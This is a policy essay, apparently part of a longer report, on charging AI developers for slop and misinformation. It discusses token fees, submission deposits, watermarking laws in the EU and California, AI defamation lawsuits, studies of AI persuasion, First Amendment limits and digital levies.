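Producer responsibility is a more refined kind of levy that makes companies pay for dealing with their products once those products become waste. Germany applied it to packaging in 1991, and many countries have since done the same. Large companies in the United Kingdom report how much packaging they supply and pay a fee per tonne, which helps to fund councils' collection and recycling. Because the fee depends on the amount supplied, nobody has to trace each piece of waste to its producer. In 2025, the first year, the fee was £423 per tonne for plastic and £192 for glass.

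An AI version of packaging fees would require developers to report how many tokens they sell and pay a fee per million into a fund for moderators, reviewers and maintainers. Charging by quantity suits packaging better, because nearly all of it becomes waste and its weight gives a fair idea of what it costs to collect. Most AI text never reaches a stranger, and the cost of a junk item depends on who has to read it. A fake bug report might contain 2,000 tokens and take maintainers 1.5 hours to deal with, which would cost $75 at $50 an hour. Recovering that would require a fee of $37,500 per million tokens.

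| Charge | Sender of 1,000 fake bug reports | Software firm using 10 billion tokens a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 per million tokens | $2 | $10,000 |
| $37,500 per million tokens | $75,000 | $375 million |
| $75 for each fake report | $75,000 | $0 |

The strongest objection to charging for all AI output is that a low fee would not deter spammers and a high one would destroy software firms. A tax on junk alone would avoid this problem, but officials would have to judge the quality of what people write, which raises free-speech problems that the next section covers.

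Some packaging schemes charge less for packaging that is easy to recycle. A token fee could likewise be lower for developers that watermark text reliably or close accounts that send spam. This would reward useful precautions, but people who have done nothing wrong would still pay most of the bill.

### Charging at the point of submission

The $75 charge in the table works because the project that receives the reports can tell which ones are baseless. Suppose the project takes a $75 deposit with each report, pays $1,000 for a real flaw and keeps the deposit if the report is baseless. A spammer with a 1% chance of being right would lose about $64 per report on average, while a careful researcher with a 50% chance would gain $462.50. The deposit deters anyone whose chance of being right is below 75/1,075, or about 7%.

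A $75 deposit would exclude some honest researchers who cannot afford to risk the money, particularly in poorer countries. At a project that pays no bounty, it would also drive away volunteers, who would be risking money with no chance of a reward. curl removed its reward instead of requiring a deposit.

Conferences have tried fees as well. For 2026, the AI conference IJCAI introduced a $100 fee per paper, which it said would support reviewers. It waived the fee for papers whose authors had no other submission, so a newcomer with one paper pays nothing, while somebody who submits ten pays $1,000.

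ICLR limits each author to 20 papers, only one of which may have no author qualified to review for the conference. About 20% of its 2026 submissions, roughly 4,000 papers, had no qualified author. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without a full review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate. Many were excellent, though, and if the usual rate was 28%, a ban on such papers would have excluded about 420 good ones. The limit of one is much less harsh, because only about 40% of the 4,000 came from authors who had submitted several. ICLR admits that the rule may hurt established researchers from other fields and tempt newcomers to add a coauthor who is qualified to review but did no work on the paper.

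These limits also affect people who do not use AI, but only those who submit a lot, and they do not restrict private uses of AI. The project or conference that sets a limit also has to read the submissions, so it has good reason to set the limit carefully.

A platform that earns money from slop has much less reason to limit it. Amazon capped self-publishing authors at three new books a day in 2023, and Deezer leaves fully AI-made music out of its recommendations, but YouTube takes a share of the advertising revenue from popular slop channels. Charging platforms for the junk they show would address this better than charging developers, because platforms decide what to promote, though someone would still have to define junk.

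Developers do not pay any of these charges directly. Customers who lose deposits or have papers rejected may look for a model that makes fewer mistakes, which gives developers some reason to improve. That pressure is weaker when customers want large amounts of text and do not care whether it is right.

### Rules that developers mark their output

Governments have so far asked developers to label AI content but not to pay for the harm it does. The European Union's marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain who has to comply. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, confirmed that this grace period has ended and gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever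 is higher. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes a code of practice under which developers use several layers of machine-readable marks and deployers label deepfakes and some AI-generated text.

The EU rules cover text as well as images, audio and video. Anthropic has said that future Claude models will watermark what they write (Uuk 2026, *The Watermarking Era*). The mark indicates that Claude was probably involved but cannot be traced to a person, organisation or chat, so a website could use it to find AI text but not the spammer. A co-chair of the group that drafted the code said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. The code sets a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, and much comment spam is shorter than that.

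California's marking law also took effect in early August (Maxwell, 2026, *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*). The state rewrote it on 30 September through SB 1000, which applied immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), developers must embed hidden marks in images, video and audio where technically feasible, and provide a free tool for checking them. The old law covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, but the new one covers any generative AI system publicly accessible in California.

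The new law also deals with companies that license a model and remove the marking. A developer that knows of such a change has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee, which then has 96 hours to restore compliance or stop using the system. The developer does not have to look for violations, so it has little reason to find them. California's law does not cover text, so it leaves out junk articles, fake bug reports and unread research papers.

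Where marks exist, they show that AI was involved, not that the result is bad. Uuk cites evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. A platform that buried all marked content would penalise a careful writer who used AI to improve their English, while letting through junk from a downloadable model that doesn't mark its output. Platforms could avoid some of this by checking marked content more closely when one account posts it in bulk, because volume is a better sign of slop than the use of AI.

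## Can AI developers be made to pay for misinformation?

False claims do a different kind of harm from slop. A maintainer knows when a fake bug report has wasted an afternoon, but someone who believes a false claim usually doesn't know they have been harmed, so they don't complain.

"Misinformation" covers three problems that the law treats differently. A chatbot may falsely tell users that a named man is a rapist. A political consultant may use AI to fake a candidate's voice. Or AI may gradually leave the public believing more falsehoods and trusting reliable sources less. The man can sue and a regulator can pursue the consultant, but in the third case no particular person has a loss to claim for.

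### Lies about a named person

Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. Robert Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements that he says its AI tools produced. The statements included claims that women had accused him of rape and that he had taken part in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Google does not argue that any of the statements is true. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a Delaware Superior Court judge let the case proceed.

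Both sides treat Starbuck as a public figure for now, so he must prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Starbuck says he complained publicly in 2023 and 2024 and wrote to Google twice in the summer of 2025, before the first of the 22 statements appeared. If he can show that those people read his letters and did nothing, he may not need any new law.

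The ruling is only a small win for Starbuck. At this stage a Delaware judge asks whether a claim is possible, not whether it is likely, and Google had agreed to assume for the moment that AI output can be defamatory. Starbuck also relies on an answer from Google's AI that it had misinformed 2,843,917 users about him. That figure may be unreliable, since his complaint is that the same AI makes things up.

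OpenAI won a similar case in Georgia in May 2025 over ChatGPT's invented claim that a radio host named Walters had embezzled money. *The Listener's First Amendment* reports that the judge ruled on three grounds: the statement had no defamatory meaning, Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the judge relied on ChatGPT's warnings to users and on OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors. The Delaware judge considered that case different because the Georgia court had already heard the evidence, and because Starbuck says he told Google about the problem. A general warning may therefore give a developer less protection against errors it knows about than against errors nobody has reported.

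Businesses can sometimes estimate their losses in money. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $100 million from Google. An AI summary falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and customers cancelled contracts, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*. In the Munich case against Google, described earlier, AI summaries linked two publishers to frauds committed by other companies. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reported that the court ordered Google to stop and to pay 80% of the legal costs. Google plans to appeal. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* describes the order as a preliminary injunction, which stops the false claims but does not compensate the publishers for harm already done.

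Even for defamation, American courts cannot copy Superfund's strict liability. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not impose defamation liability without some fault, and later decisions have left that rule in place at least for matters of public concern. The law professor Eugene Volokh thinks *Gertz* leaves room for negligence claims against AI companies. He also gives the arguments against such claims in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*. Every claim costs money to defend, small developers may not find insurance, and a model cannot reliably distinguish a public official from a private person. Developers might respond by limiting what their models output about everybody.

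In 2023 an Australian mayor, Brian Hood, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had described him as guilty in a bribery case in which he was the whistleblower. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it had to write his name. Volokh considers claims strongest when a company keeps repeating a fabricated quotation after someone has alerted it. If liability were limited to such cases, developers wouldn't have to check every sentence about everyone, but blocking a name would still be the cheapest way to comply.

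### Campaigns run with AI tools

In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind it, $6 million. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. A jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in 2025.

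The commission fined Kramer for disguising the number the calls came from and pursued Lingo for vouching for that number, so it did not have to rule on whether the message was false. The company whose software cloned the voice paid nothing, just as Shell paid nothing for the spills at Arvin.

Fining the people who run a misinformation campaign works only if a court can enforce the fine. Many influence operations are run from Russia, China or Iran, so the developer may be the only party that a Western court can make pay. The developer may also be able to spot the campaign, since the operators use accounts on its servers. But making developers pay for the campaigns they report would punish those that look hardest for them, as it would with cyberattacks.

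Developers can also limit misinformation in the content itself. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. The chatbot was told to argue either for or against the theory, and it could shift belief substantially in both directions. Adding an instruction to give only accurate information greatly weakened the arguments for conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to make them. A jury could reasonably ask why another developer had not taken such a simple precaution. But someone running a downloaded model can leave the instruction out.

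### How much does AI change people's minds?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can persuade. It draws on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Elite competitive debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

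AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When limited to a human debater's speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters the researchers had coached. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people whose partner made more false claims were barely more likely to feel lied to (correlation 0.05). Readers therefore cannot be relied on to filter out falsehoods, which strengthens the case for making someone else responsible.

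When the researchers contacted 2,782 of the participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants had also agreed to the conversation, which voters rarely do.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to a debate. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21. On a finer scale of attitudes, the gap was smaller but still more than tenfold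 (0.034 standard deviations against 0.36).

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which Kalla also co-wrote, found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people. The two results are compatible if the difficulty is getting people to listen. A one-point shift could still decide a close election, but only if most voters used a chatbot slanted in the same direction.

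*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects figures from the 2026 US midterm elections that support the same conclusion. One campaign sent AI chatbot messages to voters, 1.7% of whom replied. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed for an hour or more, or 170 to 340 people out of every 100,000 voters messaged. If each long conversation were as effective as the open one in the experiment, the campaign would have changed between 36 and 71 minds per 100,000 voters.

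Tadepalli also notes that at least $187 million was spent on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, who then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weaker evidence, since many other things moved voters and the party might have lost by more without the advertisements. His figures on foreign operations are stronger evidence. OpenAI's first report on these operations covered five campaigns, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads.

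Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks AI's persuasive advantage in the lab probably does not carry over to the real world, but considers this unusually hard to measure. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will go on consuming little political news, whoever writes it. All this evidence concerns deliberate political persuasion, so it has little bearing on the ordinary mistakes chatbots make when people ask about medicines or the law, or on a slow loss of trust over many years.

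### How much falsehood would have spread anyway?

A fair bill would cover only the harm that AI adds. Suppose people saw false stories 100 million times a year before AI and 120 million times a year after it, and a perfect detector showed that AI wrote the stories behind 80 million of the later views. Charging developers for all 80 million would bill them for four times the increase, because 60 million of those views replaced views of falsehoods written by people. Some of the extra 20 million might also be due to an election or a war.

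The amount a developer owes would also have to be reduced for the false beliefs its model corrects. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, chatbots that argued against conspiracies produced more large changes in belief than those that argued for them, and participants later wrote better social media posts. A developer could fairly ask for credit for each user its model talked out of a false belief.

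Climate scientists can rerun a model without one company's emissions, but nobody has a model of what people would have believed without AI. Comparing chatbot users with non-users would not show this, because people who choose to use chatbots differ from those who don't, and non-users also read articles that chatbots wrote. Experiments like the one by Velez and colleagues avoid self-selection by assigning chatbots at random, but they cover only one issue over a few weeks.

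### What American law protects

Even if misinformation could be measured perfectly, the First Amendment would still limit the US government's power to punish it. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. Four justices reasoned that a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false, and two more thought that a narrower law could have achieved the same purpose. Governments can still punish lies that do a specific kind of harm, such as fraud, perjury and defamation, but a fee on false claims about vaccines or elections in general would probably fail.

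Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's death, Judge Anne Conway wrote that at that early stage she was "not prepared to hold" that it did. The case settled in January 2026, before any appeals court could review the question. According to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, full speech protection would probably defeat most tort claims over chatbot output. Even if chatbots have no speech rights, the obstacle might remain, because the Constitution also protects people's right to receive information, as a critic of the lawsuits argued in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

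Developers have a weaker defence in Section 230, the 1996 law that stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. It protects a company only from liability for information that somebody else provided, but a chatbot composes its own answers. Former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, told Reason that it does not cover those answers. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* draws the same conclusion from an older case, in which the housing website Roommates.com lost its immunity because it had helped create discriminatory content.

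In March 2026 a federal court in California held that Section 230 did not cover advertising text that Meta's AI had enhanced, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. The plaintiffs still lost, so losing immunity does not by itself make a company liable.

Section 230 still protects a social network that carries AI-written falsehoods posted by its users. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that would have made large platforms block deceptive AI content about elections, because it conflicted with Section 230. He also struck down a companion law against distributing such content, on First Amendment grounds. This makes it harder to charge whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, which may be the platform, since it decides how many people see a false post.

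### Trying the environmental tools

For general damage to what people believe, most of the environmental tools fail before anyone reaches the question of how much to charge.

| Tool | What it would need | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | A person with a recognised injury | Worse information is not one, and liability for speech usually requires fault |
| Market-share liability | A proven total, and products of similar risk | No total exists, and some models mislead far more than others |
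| Ambient charge | A reliable measure of public error | Surveys are too imprecise |
| Corrective charge on false claims | An official list of falsehoods | The First Amendment |
| Public nuisance | A shared right that the developer invaded | Courts have not recognised a right to accurate public debate |
| Levy paid into a fund | A definition of who pays | Little effect on conduct |

The ambient charge needs no tracing, but developers would probably be paying mostly for chance and for whatever else had been in the news. A government could survey the public each year on a set of settled facts and charge every large developer when the share of wrong answers rose. AI's effect on that share is likely to be small. The covert chatbot in the experiment was designed to mislead, and it moved opinion by about 1 point. If 30% of people get a question wrong, surveys of 10,000 people in two successive years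 can only measure the change to within about 1.3 points either way.

A public nuisance claim is less likely to fail when a government sues over a specific deception with measurable costs. A city that had to rerun an election because of faked official messages could document what it spent, much as the EPA documents its cleanup costs. The city would still have to show that the developer did something wrong.

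### A levy that ignores content

A tax on an AI company's revenue does not require anyone to decide what is true. It could pay for local journalism, fact-checking or research, but like the flat fees on petrol tanks, it would not reward a developer for taking more care.

Taxes on digital advertising are the closest existing example. Maryland passed the first in the United States in 2021. It applies to companies with more than $100 million in worldwide revenue, and its rate rises from 2.5% to 10% with company size, regardless of what the advertisements say. Since 2020, Britain has charged large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces 2% of their UK revenue. Google responded by adding a 2% fee to advertisers' bills for ads shown in the UK, which passed much of the cost to customers and left the company little reason to change its service.

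Maryland's tax has been in court almost from the start. A state judge struck it down in 2022, partly because she thought it discriminated against online business, which the federal Internet Tax Freedom Act forbids. Maryland's highest court threw out that decision the next year because the companies should have gone to the state's tax authorities first. In August 2025, a federal appeals court struck down a clause that banned companies from showing the tax as a separate item on customers' bills, because it restricted what they could say about the tax. The rest of the tax remained in force.

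Older cases about newspapers show that a tax can be unconstitutional even if it ignores content. Minnesota once taxed the ink and paper that publishers used, and exempted the first $100,000 of purchases a year. The publisher of the *Minneapolis Star* paid about two-thirds of the revenue in 1974. Although nobody had shown that the state meant to punish the paper, the Supreme Court struck the tax down in 1983 because a special tax on a few publishers gives a government a way to threaten them. In 1991, in *Leathers v. Medlock*, the court let Arkansas apply its general sales tax to cable television.

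If courts decide that AI output is speech, a levy on five named developers would look much like Minnesota's tax. Extending an ordinary sales tax to AI subscriptions and other software would be far safer legally. But the broader the tax, the less it has to do with misinformation, and a firm that sells accounting software would be helping to pay for misinformation it didn't produce.

A levy could give developers some incentive if it rewarded conduct that officials can check without judging political claims. For example, it could reward developers whose models guess less often when they don't know the answer. In 2025 OpenAI compared two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, GPT-5 thinking mini, answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined to answer 52%. The two models were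 right about equally often, but the older one gave almost three times as many wrong answers. That difference depends largely on how a developer trains its model, so a discount for models that decline to answer when unsure would reward something the developer can control.

A developer could earn the discount by training its model to do well only on the test, so the questions would have to stay secret and change often. The discount would have no effect on propagandists, who tell the model what to argue. It would also still tie a tax to the content of answers, which a court might not accept even for plain facts such as the date of a battle.

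Some economists would instead use a tax to change companies' business model. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson proposed a 50% tax on digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year, hoping to push companies away from selling attention and towards subscriptions. This could weaken the reward for spreading sensational falsehoods without anyone having to decide which claims are false, but it would do little about chatbots already funded by subscriptions.

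### Europe's duty to look for risks

The European Union has taken a different approach with the Digital Services Act. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year whether their services create "systemic risks", including risks to elections, public debate and public health. They must take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

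The duty concerns how a service works, so the Commission does not have to prove that a particular post is false or that it misled anyone. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for a misleading verification badge, a poor public database of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. X had not given those researchers enough data for anyone outside the company to measure misinformation on the platform properly. If the rules make platforms disclose more, the disclosures could eventually provide some of the evidence that a charge would need.

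The Act also contains a small industry-funded pool. Platforms pay an annual fee, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income, to cover the cost of supervising them. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the fees set for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal document, but it kept the fees in effect for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the error. The fee pays regulators rather than victims, but it shows that a levy to fund supervision can survive a legal challenge to its details.

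These rules fit chatbots imperfectly because lawmakers wrote them for services that show users other people's posts or pages. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU by autumn 2025, well over the threshold for a search engine. A separate EU code of practice asks developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

An American state could not simply copy the duty. California required online services to assess whether children might see harmful material and to plan how to reduce the risk. A federal appeals court blocked the requirement in 2024, reasoning that it forced companies to give opinions about speech and act as censors for the state. A duty to report less contentious facts, such as error rates or the number of fake accounts closed, would be more likely to survive a court challenge.

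### Who would decide what is false?

Critics object that any charge for misinformation lets officials decide what is true, and that officials will use this power against their opponents. In the Bloomberg Government article, the critic of the chatbot lawsuits warned that without speech protection a government could order chatbots to recognise only two genders. Honest officials would also make mistakes. From February to May 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made, then stopped after the US government reopened the question of where the virus came from. If a regulator had been charging for each such post, companies would have had a financial reason to keep removing them.

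Courts already decide what is false in defamation and fraud cases, but the claimant must identify a particular statement and prove that it did harm, and the judge is independent of the government. These protections explain why a case like Starbuck's worries people less than a ministry that sets a price on untrue statements. The method does not extend to public knowledge in general, because there is no claimant to carry the burden of proof.

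The reply is stronger, though still incomplete, for levies and duties that do not depend on whether individual claims are true. A platform that could be fined 6% of its turnover may delete lawful posts to please a regulator that never asked it to, and the people who wrote them may not find out why. Legislators could reduce this danger by limiting fines to concrete failures, such as ignoring a documented complaint, withholding data from researchers or skipping a required test. A developer could then dispute a fine in court without the court having to decide contested facts, such as where a virus came from.
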